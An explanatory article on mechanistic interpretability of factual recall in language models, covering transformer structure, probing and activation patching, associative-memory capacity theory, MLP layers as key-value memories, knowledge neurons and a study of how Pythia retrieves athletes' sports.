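# How neural networks store and retrieve learned information

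## Where a network can hold information

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions, with simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, or parameters. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, has billions of weights, which a training procedure adjusts bit by bit until the network predicts text well. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research into how trained networks work internally, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out that developers design the training procedure but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

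Such a network can still supply facts. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" as its running example, and the network will continue it with "German". The network has no table of politicians and languages to consult, so whatever it retains from the training sentences about Merkel is in its weights, mixed with everything else it learned.

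### Weights and activations

As a network processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. These are specific to that input and disappear after the run, whereas the weights persist and are the same for every input.

The difference between weights and activations matters because a network can get an answer from either. With the bare prompt about Merkel, "German" has to come from the weights. If a sentence added before the prompt says that, in this story, Merkel grew up speaking Danish, the network may continue with "Danish" instead, even though no weight has changed. Activations carry the information from the added sentence to the position where the answer is due. If the network is run again without that sentence, the information is no longer available.

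A learned fact still has to pass through the activations, because only the activations differ from one input to the next. Retrieval here means that the weights produce activations containing the relevant information, at a position where the rest of the network can use it.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (a name like "Merkel" may take two). GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, the network looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, in a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry. In the largest version of GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 numbers. Older models add a second vector that marks the token's position in the text, while many newer ones add position information later, in the attention step.

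From then on, each position in the text has a running vector of that same length, the residual stream. GPT-2's biggest version passes it through 48 layers, and every layer does the same kind of thing to it:

*x*′ = *x* + *a* + *m*

Here *x* is the vector coming in, *a* is what the layer's attention heads add, and *m* is what its MLP adds after reading *x* + *a*. (The formula omits a rescaling step before each part.) Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and all the earlier layers' contributions, a point central to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Something that layer 3 writes is still there at layer 20 unless another layer writes its negative. The paper reports hints that some components do this, perhaps because space is limited. An MLP layer typically has four times as many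 neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

The attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. Take a head working at the last token, "is". It multiplies the vector there by one learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vectors at this and all earlier positions by another to get keys. The better a key matches the query, the larger that position's share *A* in what the head collects, and the shares add up to 1. In symbols, with *i* the current position and *j* running over the positions up to it,

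*a*ᵢ = Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *x*ⱼ *W*_V *W*_O

for a single head, and the layer adds up the results of all its heads. The matrices *W*_V and *W*_O decide what the head takes from the source position and how it writes this at the destination. So a head can act as a kind of lookup in the prompt, but it can never look ahead to later tokens.

The MLP has the opposite limitation: it works on one position at a time and cannot see the others. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* sets out the standard formulas, it computes

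*m* = σ((*x* + *a*) *W*_up) *W*_down

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. Each neuron has a vector in *W*_up that it reads by and a vector in *W*_down that it writes, in proportion to how strongly it responds. Researchers often describe the pair as a key and a value.

After the last layer, the network multiplies the vector at "is" by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and "German" should get the highest one.

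This structure limits how the answer can reach the position of "is". The embedding of "is" contains nothing about Merkel, and the MLPs at that position take only that position's vector as input. The layers can work out "German" at the name's position and a head can carry it across, or a head can carry over who the sentence is about and a later layer can supply the language. The weights that might hold the fact include the embeddings, the matrices of every head, and the MLPs of every layer.

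### How training puts facts into weights

During training, the network reads text and, at each position, assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Its loss there is −log *p*, which is large when *p* is small. Backpropagation computes how the loss *L* would change if each weight *w* moved slightly, and the optimizer moves the weight in the direction that reduces the loss. In the simplest version, *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size. Suppose the text says that Merkel's native language is German. The error at "German" leads to adjustments all over the network, wherever a small change to a weight would have improved the prediction. The fact ends up wherever the adjustments from many sentences accumulate, in weights that training on other facts also adjusts, because no step in the procedure picks a location for it.

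Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) observed this under controlled conditions in *How do language models learn facts?*. They trained small transformers, with eight layers by default, on biographies of invented people, each with a unique name and six attributes such as birthplace and employer. They tested the networks on sentence patterns that had not been used for that person in training, so memorizing sentences would not help. The networks first learned general statistics, such as how common each birthplace is. Progress then stalled before they learned who was born where. The length of this stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

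The researchers attribute the stall to attention still forming the link from the attribute back to the name. Until that link exists, the error at the birthplace spreads over irrelevant tokens instead of reaching the name. When they gave a fresh network the attention patterns of one that had got past the stall, the stall disappeared. This suggests that where a network stores a fact depends partly on which routes through the network exist when it trains on that fact.

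In ordinary training, models learn facts gradually and can forget them. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) shows that each time the open model OLMo encountered a fact, it assigned that fact a slightly higher probability, then partly forgot it before the next encounter. *LMEnt* (2025) shows that models lost some facts even during stretches of training where the subject and the answer appeared together a thousand times or more.

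### Tools for looking inside

To test for facts in bulk, researchers usually write them as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris) or (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German). The prompt supplies the subject and relation, and the network has to produce the object. Triples are easy to generate and grade, though plenty of knowledge does not fit this format. Most of this research uses four tools.

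*Probing* means training a small classifier, usually a linear one, to predict some property from the activations. For example, a researcher could collect the vectors at the name's position for a few thousand people and train a probe to predict each person's mother tongue. If the probe works on people outside its training set, the vectors carry the information in an accessible form, but this doesn't show that the network uses it.

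The *logit lens* multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if the network ended there. If "German" scores high at layer 20, it is already a likely output at that layer. An uninterpretable result is much weaker evidence that the information is absent, because earlier layers may hold it in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, but a variant with a trained correction for each layer gave interpretable results from earlier layers.

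*Ablation* switches a component off by setting its output to zero or to its average value. If the answer disappears, the component mattered for this prompt, but perhaps only for a general reason, such as detecting that the text is in English.

*Activation patching* is more selective. Researchers run the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as the Merkel prompt and the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose answer is "English", and copy an activation from one run into the other. If a Merkel activation changes the Gates run's answer to "German", that activation is sufficient to carry the difference. If a Gates activation stops the Merkel run from answering "German", the activation it replaced was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two tests can disagree. When either of two components can produce the answer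 alone, replacing one changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both. Patching also finds only what differs between the prompts. Because a component that registers "the answer is a language" does the same in both runs, patching doesn't detect it.

### What "stored" can mean

Someone who says that a network has stored a fact may mean that it answers correctly, that a probe can read the answer from its activations, or that removing part of the network stops it from answering correctly. Experiments have found cases where one of these is true and another is not.

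Whether a model can produce a fact depends on how it is asked, so a single wrong answer is poor evidence that the fact is missing from its weights. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually reproduce it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted a fact as known only if the model could answer four questions about it: two wordings in the original direction, and two that gave the object and asked for the subject. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall 25 to 33 percent when they had to answer without reasoning first.

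Perhaps a probe can find what the questions miss. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) set out to measure this in *Inside-Out*, with a definition of knowledge that works for outputs and internals alike. For a question *q*, pair each correct answer *a* with each plausible wrong answer *ã*, and let *S* be any method of scoring answers with the model. The degree of knowledge is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

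*K* = (number of pairs with *S*(*q*, *a*) > *S*(*q*, *ã*)) / (number of pairs)

One of the questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Pairing each of the two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Google's Gemma 2 9B assigns "BMW" a much higher probability than the other answers, and its probabilities rank the correct answer above the wrong one in only three pairs. A linear probe on the model's activations ranks all eight pairs correctly.

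Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe showed on average 40 percent more knowledge than the best score based on the model's output probabilities. In 9 percent of questions, it ranked the correct answer first even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. But the probe read the activations after the model had processed the question together with a candidate answer, so the result is closer to recognition than to recall. The fact has left some trace in the weights, and processing the answer is enough to make that trace detectable in the activations.

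Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge is hidden. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered YES every time. A probe distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the gap between the model's own logits for YES and NO also distinguished them, with a score of 0.89, so much of what the probe found was already available in the output. The model always answered YES because its logits were shifted too far in that direction. Moving the threshold for answering YES raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

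Their task was logic, not recall of facts, so their result does not refute the Volvo result. But it shows how easily a probe can be credited with finding information that was already in the outputs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) similarly found that adding activations to a good error detector that used only outputs improved it by at most 0.06 on the same scale, and by less than 0.005 on one of its two tasks. Gekhman and colleagues compared their probe with only three kinds of output score, but their definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible one. The 40 percent is probably best read as an upper estimate for those models and questions.

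Removal can mislead in both directions about where information is stored. One mistake is to conclude that weights store a fact because the model gets it wrong without them. Some language models have a few individual weights, out of billions, that the whole model depends on. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) reports that setting these weights to zero in the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) more than 3,600-fold. Its accuracy on a four-choice science test fell to 27 percent, close to guessing. The damaged model would probably get Merkel's mother tongue wrong too, but that wouldn't show that those few weights stored her biography, because the network cannot run properly without them.

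If a network still gives the right answer after a part is removed, that part may still have been involved in recalling the fact. Hochman and colleagues looked for small sets of layers that were enough, when applied at the subject's position, to produce the right answer. In Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, they found a second, different set for 80 percent of the facts they tested. They could not tell whether the model normally uses these second sets or whether they are leftovers from training.

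## Storing many pairs in one matrix

Training stores many facts in the same weights, so the network has to retrieve one fact without the others. The simplest model of how this can work is a linear associative memory, a matrix that turns a key vector into a value vector or a close approximation of it. For the Merkel prompt, the key would represent Merkel and the question about her language, and the value would represent "German".

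### Adding up outer products

Suppose there are *n* pairs to store, each with a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ, both columns of *d* numbers. The outer product *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ is a *d*-by-*d* table that contains every number in the value multiplied by every number in the key. The memory is the sum of these tables:

*W* = Σᵢ *v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ

To look up pair *j*, multiply *W* by its key. Each outer product then contributes its own value, scaled by the dot product of its key with *k*ⱼ:

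*W* *k*ⱼ = (*k*ⱼ · *k*ⱼ) *v*ⱼ + Σᵢ (*k*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) *v*ᵢ

where the sum on the right covers every pair except *j*. If the keys have length 1, the first term is exactly the right value. The rest is interference, to which each other value contributes in proportion to how much its key overlaps with *k*ⱼ. If all the keys are at right angles to one another, the overlaps are zero and recall is exact.

Two pairs in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Let the keys be *k*₁ = (1, 0) and *k*₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with values *v*₁ = (1, 0) and *v*₂ = (0, 1). The keys both have length 1 and their dot product is 0.6. Adding the two outer products gives a matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the lookups come out as

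*W* *k*₁ = (1, 0.6) and *W* *k*₂ = (0.6, 1)

Both are wrong as vectors, since each contains 0.6 of the other value. But a language model doesn't need the exact vector, as long as the right token gets the highest logit. Each logit is a dot product. (1, 0.6) has a dot product of 1 with *v*₁ and 0.6 with *v*₂, while (0.6, 1) has 0.6 with *v*₁ and 1 with *v*₂, so the right value gets the highest logit in both cases.

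In this example, the zeros in the values keep the two pairs in separate rows. Ordinary vectors have few zeros, so every pair adds something to every weight, and damage to a single weight slightly disturbs every stored pair. It is still easy to remove a pair by subtracting its outer product, although this changes the whole matrix. *Optimizing Large Language Models with Chained LMOs* (2026) notes that this kind of change, called a rank-one update, can also edit a fact in a transformer's MLP.

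### From correlation memories to Hopfield networks

This scheme is much older than language models. In *A Simple Neural Network Generating an Interactive Memory*, Anderson (1972) assumed that the connection between two neurons changes in proportion to the product of their activities, which builds an outer product one entry at a time. In *Correlation Matrix Memories*, Kohonen (1972) derived the interference term, which he called crosstalk, and showed that the memory works even with much of the matrix missing. In one simulation, he stored two patterns on a grid of 140 points using 4,000 randomly placed connections instead of the full matrix's 19,600. A key that resembled one of the patterns retrieved most of that pattern.

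Replacing the plain sum of outer products with a better choice of *W* removes the interference completely, provided that no key is a weighted sum of the others. Kohonen and Matti Ruohonen showed this in *Representation of Associated Data by Matrix Operators* (1973). In the example above, the matrix with rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) returns both values exactly.

But this works only up to about *d* pairs, because any other key in *d* dimensions is a weighted sum of *d* independent keys. Suppose we add a third key to the example, (0, 1), which equals 1.25*k*₂ − 0.75*k*₁. Any matrix that returns the exact values for the first two keys must return 1.25*v*₂ − 0.75*v*₁ for the third, regardless of the value we wanted to store with it.

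Hopfield networks, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982, use outer products to complete damaged patterns. Each pattern assigns +1 or −1 to every neuron and serves as its own key. In the form given by *In Search of Dispersed Memories*, a neuron switches to the sign of its weighted input,

*x*ⱼ ← sign(Σₖ *W*ⱼₖ*x*ₖ)

and repeated updates lower an energy function until the network settles in a local minimum. If the stored patterns are minima, a damaged copy of one tends to settle into the original. *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding* puts the capacity at only 0.138 patterns per neuron, or about 138 patterns for 1,000 neurons. One reason it is so low is that the network has to reconstruct the pattern itself, neuron by neuron, instead of choosing from a list of stored values. Later versions with stronger nonlinearities hold far more, and one of them is closely related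 to the attention step in transformers.

### Why choosing the best match allows far more pairs

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles. If two of them have length 1, their dot product is typically around 1/√*d*, or 0.03 for *d* = 1,000. To recall by best match, compute a score for each candidate value *v*ⱼ when the key is *k*ᵢ:

*s*ⱼᵢ = *v*ⱼ · (*W* *k*ᵢ)

With the plain sum, the right value scores about 1. A wrong value's score is the sum of about *n* terms, and nearly every term is the product of two small overlaps, one between values and one between keys. Each of these products is about 1/√*d* × 1/√*d* = 1/*d* in size and is as likely to be negative as positive. The terms largely cancel, so their sum grows only with √*n*, and a wrong value typically scores around √*n*/*d* above or below zero. That distance stays below 1 until *n* approaches *d*².

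For example, with *n* = 10,000 pairs and *d* = 1,000, the interference in the recalled vector has a length of about √(*n*/*d*), or about three times the length of the right value, so the vector is useless as a copy of that value. But the interference doesn't point toward any particular candidate, and it shifts a typical score by only about 0.1.

The right value has to beat every competitor, including the strongest. Among *n* random scores, the largest is about √(2 log *n*) times the typical size, where log is the natural logarithm. Setting this equal to the right value's score of 1 gives

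√(2*n* log *n*)/*d* = 1, or *n* log *n*/*d*² = 1/2

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) proved in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* that with random keys and values, the plain sum stores on the order of *d*² pairs, apart from logarithmic factors. The vectors must overlap to reach this capacity, because at most *d* keys can all be at right angles to each other.

### The exact limit

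Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* that the estimate of 1/2 is the exact limit for any matrix when the keys and values are drawn from a Gaussian distribution and *n* and *d* become large. Below the limit, there is almost certainly a matrix that gets every pair right, and above it there almost certainly isn't.

The proof of impossibility starts from the requirement that *v*ᵢ · (*W* *k*ᵢ) − *v*ⱼ · (*W* *k*ᵢ) be positive for every pair *i* and every competitor *j*. The proof then shows that, above the limit, some positively weighted sum of these differences is zero for every possible *W*, so they can't all be positive.

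Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, independently arrived at the same number using methods from statistical physics. They also give a quick argument for why *n* log *n* should be compared with *d*². A random matrix ranks the right value first for one key with probability 1/*n*, so it succeeds for all *n* keys with probability roughly *n*⁻ⁿ, or *e* to the power −*n* log *n*. The matrix has *d*² adjustable numbers to make up for that low probability.

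For *d* = 1,000, the limit is *n* log *n* = 500,000, which gives about 46,500 pairs. The matrix has a million weights, so it can store at most one pair for roughly every 20 weights, or about 0.7 bits per weight if choosing one of *n* values counts as log₂ *n* bits. The plain sum of outer products reaches only *n* log *n* = *d*²/8 = 125,000, or about 13,200 pairs.

The plain sum falls short because interference also affects the right value's score, which is 1 on average but varies as much as the others. Most keys would still work close to the limit of 1/2, but among tens of thousands, some have both a low correct score and a strong competitor. Many other correct scores are higher than they need to be. Giorlandino and colleagues found that the optimal matrix leaves the wrong scores as spread out as before but brings the correct ones close together, just above the level that the strongest competitor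 is likely to reach.

Barnfield and colleagues reach the limit with a simple correction. They store all the pairs as a plain sum in most of the dimensions, check which keys fail or only narrowly succeed, and store extra outer products for those keys in a small set of reserved dimensions.

These figures are for very large matrices, and convergence is slow. In simulations, trained matrices of moderate size hold more pairs than the limit predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a more accurate formula, *d*² = *n*(2 log *n* − 3 log log *n*). When they fitted the last coefficient to their simulations, they got −2.97 instead of −3. For *d* = 1,000, the formula would raise the limit from 46,500 to about 67,000.

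Attention heads use a product of two narrower matrices, which limits the rank of the result. Giorlandino and colleagues proved that a matrix with half the full rank can still reach a load of 0.46, and one with a quarter of the full rank can reach 0.31. At a quarter of the full rank, the two factors together have only half as many weights as the full matrix. It is still unknown whether a low-rank matrix could exceed these loads when all keys share the same candidate values.

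An early layer might only need to keep the right value among the strong candidates, so that later layers can narrow them down. Barnfield and colleagues therefore also studied a looser test, in which the right value has to score higher than the average of the top fraction *r* of its competitors. This guarantees it a place in that top fraction. The limit then no longer includes a logarithm and is a fixed multiple of *d*² that depends on *r*. For *d* = 1,000, their formula gives about 123,000 pairs if the right value has to be in the top 1 percent, and about 246,000 for the top 10 percent. But 1 percent of 123,000 is still more than a thousand candidates for later layers to narrow down.

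### What gradient descent finds

That a good matrix exists doesn't mean training will find it, especially when some facts are much more common than others. Kim, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory*, studied this with random, overlapping keys. They made the *i*-th most common pair appear with a frequency *p*ᵢ proportional to 1/*i*^α, where α is greater than 1. Starting from a matrix of zeros, the first step of gradient descent adds roughly

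Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*v*ᵢ*k*ᵢᵀ

which is the plain sum of outer products again, except that common pairs count for more. Interference from the most common pairs has a size of about 1/√*d* and drowns out any pair with a lower frequency than that. One step therefore recovers only about *d*^(1/2α) pairs. For *d* = 1,000 and α = 1.5, that is about ten, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Further gradient steps store many more pairs. Once the matrix gets the common pairs right, they contribute little to the error, so later updates can store rarer ones. In the analysis by Kim and colleagues, the number of stored pairs eventually approaches the order of *d*². This part of their theory simplifies learning by treating each pair as either fully learned or not learned at all.

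They compared gradient descent with Muon, an optimizer that does well in training large language models. Muon rescales each update so that all its directions have about the same strength, which prevents common pairs from dominating. Its first step recovers about *d*^(1+1/2α) pairs, or 10,000 in the same example. This lead doesn't last, and once gradient descent has recovered more than *d* pairs, both methods approach *d*² at the same rate.

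In a transformer, attention also has to find the key among the other tokens. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, trained a one-layer transformer on sequences in which a special vector marked one token as relevant, and the network had to output that token's partner. For short sequences, *d*² only had to grow roughly in proportion to vocabulary size, which is close to the best possible. When the sequences had as many tokens as the vocabulary, *d* itself had to grow roughly in proportion to vocabulary size, so the advantage of overlapping keys disappeared.

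Those results are for three steps of gradient descent. More training data and longer training both reduced the required size. After 16 passes through the data with Adam, a common optimizer, the capacity was again close to the best possible. This suggests that matrices can come near their theoretical capacity in practice, but that how much they store depends on the amount of data and the length of training as well as the number of weights.

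### What the model leaves out

So far, each key has had its own value, but real facts often share values. "German", for example, is the right answer for millions of people. Nichani and colleagues point out that capacity can fall to the order of *d* when values are shared. If there are only two possible values, the choice between them depends on *W* only through the vector *W*ᵀ(*v*₁ − *v*₂). This vector has to separate one group of keys from the other, and it has only *d* adjustable numbers, compared with *d*² in *W*.

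The model also has no relations. A network has to combine "Merkel" with "mother tongue" to get one answer and with "birthplace" to get another, whereas the matrix is given a finished key. Nichani and colleagues partly addressed this with a task in which a subject and a relation appear among irrelevant tokens. They proved that a one-layer transformer can store a number of facts roughly proportional to its number of parameters, and that either the attention weights or the MLP can store them. In a simplified version, they also showed that training goes through a stage where the answer depends only on the relation. At that stage, the network can name a plausible language but not the correct one for that person, much like the networks of Zucchet and colleagues before they learned each person's birthplace.

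These theories assume that keys and values are random and fixed, whereas a real network learns its embeddings and everything else that shapes a key. Nichani and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that many parts of a network share the same embeddings, so the embeddings can't be arranged to suit any single matrix. Even so, the assumption leaves out the possibility that training moves apart keys that the network often confuses, or gives similar keys to subjects that share an answer.

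Finally, the model is linear. Nichani and colleagues also analyzed a memory with a row of *m* neurons between two matrices, as in an MLP layer, and found that it can store on the order of *m* × *d* pairs, so adding neurons increases capacity without lengthening the vectors. In their construction, the neurons together approximately raise the overlap between two keys to a power. When squared, an overlap of 1 stays at 1 but an overlap of 0.03 becomes 0.0009, so interference from the other pairs shrinks while the right value keeps its full strength.

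## MLP layers as lookup tables

The memories described so far each consist of a single matrix. An MLP layer has two matrices with a nonlinear step between them, and MLP layers contain most of a transformer's weights. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) puts the share at two-thirds. If the residual stream has *d* dimensions, a typical transformer layer has 8*d*² weights in its MLP and 4*d*² in its attention heads.

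### One neuron at a time

Write *z* for *x* + *a*, the vector that the MLP takes as input. The MLP formula then splits into a sum with one term per neuron:

*m* = Σᵢ σ(*z* · *k*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

Here *k*ᵢ is the neuron's key, a column of *W*_up, and *v*ᵢ is its value, a row of *W*_down. Without σ, this would be the sum of outer products from the previous section. σ ensures that a poor match between input and key adds little or nothing. ReLU, the common choice for σ, turns every negative number into zero. Unlike the shares in an attention head, the neurons' activations don't have to add up to 1, so many neurons can fire at once.

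Some models also add a learned constant, called a bias, to the dot product, as in the version of the formula in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A bias lets a neuron respond only when two things are present together. Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, works through an idealized example with the text "Michael Jordan plays". An attention head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan", so the vector there has a component for the first name and another for the surname. Suppose that a neuron's key is the sum of those two directions and its bias is −1. Its activation is then

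ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

an expression that Google DeepMind researchers used in a study of athletes described below. For Michael Jordan this gives 1. For Michael Smith or any other Jordan it gives 0. If the neuron's value vector is the sum of a "plays basketball" direction and a "Chicago Bulls player" direction, the neuron adds both facts whenever it fires, and a later attention head can carry "basketball" to the position where the answer is due.

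An MLP layer needs its nonlinear step to work as a lookup table. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If a linear map scored names by whether the person played basketball, the scores for these two names would have to add up to the same total as the scores for "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan", because both pairs contain the same first and last names. If the real players scored high, at least one of the invented names would also have to score high.

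Beckmann describes the first matrix as combining features and the second as recalling them, but he concedes that the mathematics allows either description of any matrix. He suggests a test that takes the absolute values of the weights leading to each output feature and divides the largest by their sum. A ratio near 1 would mean that one input feature triggers the output almost alone, as in recall. He leaves the question of whether trained networks show a clear division to future work.

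### Gated neurons

Most recent language models use a gated MLP, usually a variety called SwiGLU. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, list Llama 3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3 as examples. Each neuron has two vectors to read by, *g*ᵢ and *u*ᵢ, and multiplies the two matches:

*m* = Σᵢ swish(*z* · *g*ᵢ) (*z* · *u*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

where swish(*t*) = *t*/(1 + *e*⁻ᵗ), a smooth relative of ReLU. The product is zero if either match is zero. So a neuron with "Michael" as *g*ᵢ and "Jordan" as *u*ᵢ detects the full name without any bias. The second factor can also be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its value vector instead of adding it. One gated neuron can therefore push an answer up for some inputs and down for others.

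### What neurons in trained models respond to

The formula is exact whether or not people can interpret the keys and values of a trained network. Geva and colleagues looked for interpretable patterns in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten neurons from each layer and retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled neuron, and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers, most patterns concerned wording, such as fragments that end with "substitutes". In the upper layers, more concerned meaning, such as fragments about television shows.

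"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" interprets each value vector by multiplying it by the unembedding matrix, as the logit lens does with the residual stream. One neuron in layer 15 promotes the word "each", which was also the next word in 68 percent of the 50 fragments that activated it most. Few neurons fit this pattern. In the upper layers, up to 3.5 percent of neurons most strongly promoted the actual next word of the fragment that activated them most, and in the lower ten layers almost none did. The upper-layer rate is still far above the 0.0004 percent expected by chance.

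Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for groups of related tokens that a value vector promotes, instead of a single next word. If a neuron adds *c* times its value vector *v*, it multiplies the probability of a token with unembedding vector *e* by exp(*c* *e* · *v*), before the softmax rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. One value vector in GPT-2 promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Annotators linked 37 percent of the top tokens of GPT-2's value vectors to a concept, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. The researchers also made GPT-2's text almost 50 percent less toxic by increasing the strength of only ten value vectors.

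A lookup in an MLP layer returns a blend of many neurons' outputs. In the Wikipedia model, between 10 and 50 percent of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input. In at least 68 percent of cases, the token that the layer promoted most was not the top token of any single neuron.

### Knowledge neurons

None of this shows that neurons hold facts such as the capital of Ireland. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for neurons that do, using BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks in text. They gave each neuron a score for its contribution to the probability *P* of the correct answer:

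score = *w* ∫₀¹ *P*′(α*w*) dα

Here *w* is the neuron's normal activation and *P*′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. The integral adds up those changes as the activation rises from zero to *w*, so the score equals how much the neuron adds to the probability when everything else stays fixed. The researchers approximated the integral in 20 steps. They kept neurons that scored high on most of the prompts for a fact, to filter out those that responded to a particular wording.

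"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because the researchers adjusted the selection threshold for each relation until the average lay between two and five. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while facts with different relations shared almost none. Setting the neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 percent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 percent. The two neurons for Ireland's capital responded strongly to sentences stating that Dublin is the capital and weakly to sentences that merely mentioned both places.

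In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. They found one BERT neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", and this grammatical information was as localized as factual information. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, though that word is grammatical with a singular noun and only appears more often with plurals. They concluded that MLPs store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

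They also showed that these neurons rarely determine the output. Suppressing the grammar neurons reversed at most 5.2 percent of the model's predictions. For facts, they cite an earlier evaluation in which modifying knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer in 2 to 48 percent of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

The low success rates are a serious problem for the idea that a handful of neurons holds a fact. The grammar result is less of a problem for the key-value interpretation, because the formula doesn't require values to be facts. A lookup table can contain both "these goes with plural nouns" and "Dublin goes with Ireland", and training a network only to predict text doesn't require it to store them separately. Dai and colleagues also scored neurons at the position of the blank, and most of those they found were in the top layers. These neurons might help to express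 an answer that earlier layers had already retrieved.

### How Pythia looks up an athlete's sport

*Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2023) attempts to explain one lookup completely. The Google DeepMind team studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, on prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players, for each of whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50 percent.

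They first worked out which layers did what (the numbering starts at 0). Attention in layers 0 and 1 brings the parts of the name together at its last token. MLPs 2 to 6 turn this combination into a vector that contains the sport. From layer 16 on, attention heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt. Google DeepMind tested the account by replacing parts of the model with simpler ones:

| Version of the model | Accuracy |
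|---|---|
| Original, on the selected athletes | 100% |
| Everything from layer 16 on replaced by a linear readout at the name | 98% |
| Same readout applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Readout after layer 6, with only the name as input and no attention from layer 2 on | 85% |

The researchers built the readout from the weights of one attention head and the unembedding, so they did not need to train it on the answers. For two-token names, they reduced the lookup to five MLP layers acting on the sum of two vectors, one for each token. This small network, extracted from a language model, produced the correct sport for 86 percent of athletes, compared with about a third for guessing.

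Two experiments gave evidence against the simplest hypothesis about how the five layers do this. Under that hypothesis, many neurons each detect a combination of name parts, as in the Michael Jordan example, and directly output everything the model knows about that person. The layers would then work in parallel, but cutting the connections between them reduced performance. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about Jordan, but when the team ablated neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about him, the effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers were both years.

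A further test measured where the combination of names takes place. For a neuron's activation *A*, compute

*A*(Michael Jordan) − *A*(Michael, other surname) − *A*(other first name, Jordan) + *A*(both other)

This quantity is 0 if the two parts of the name add up, and 1 for a neuron that fires fully for Michael Jordan and not at all otherwise. For neurons that directly influenced the readout, typically only about 23 percent of it came from the neuron's own nonlinear step, and most of the combining had already happened in earlier neurons.

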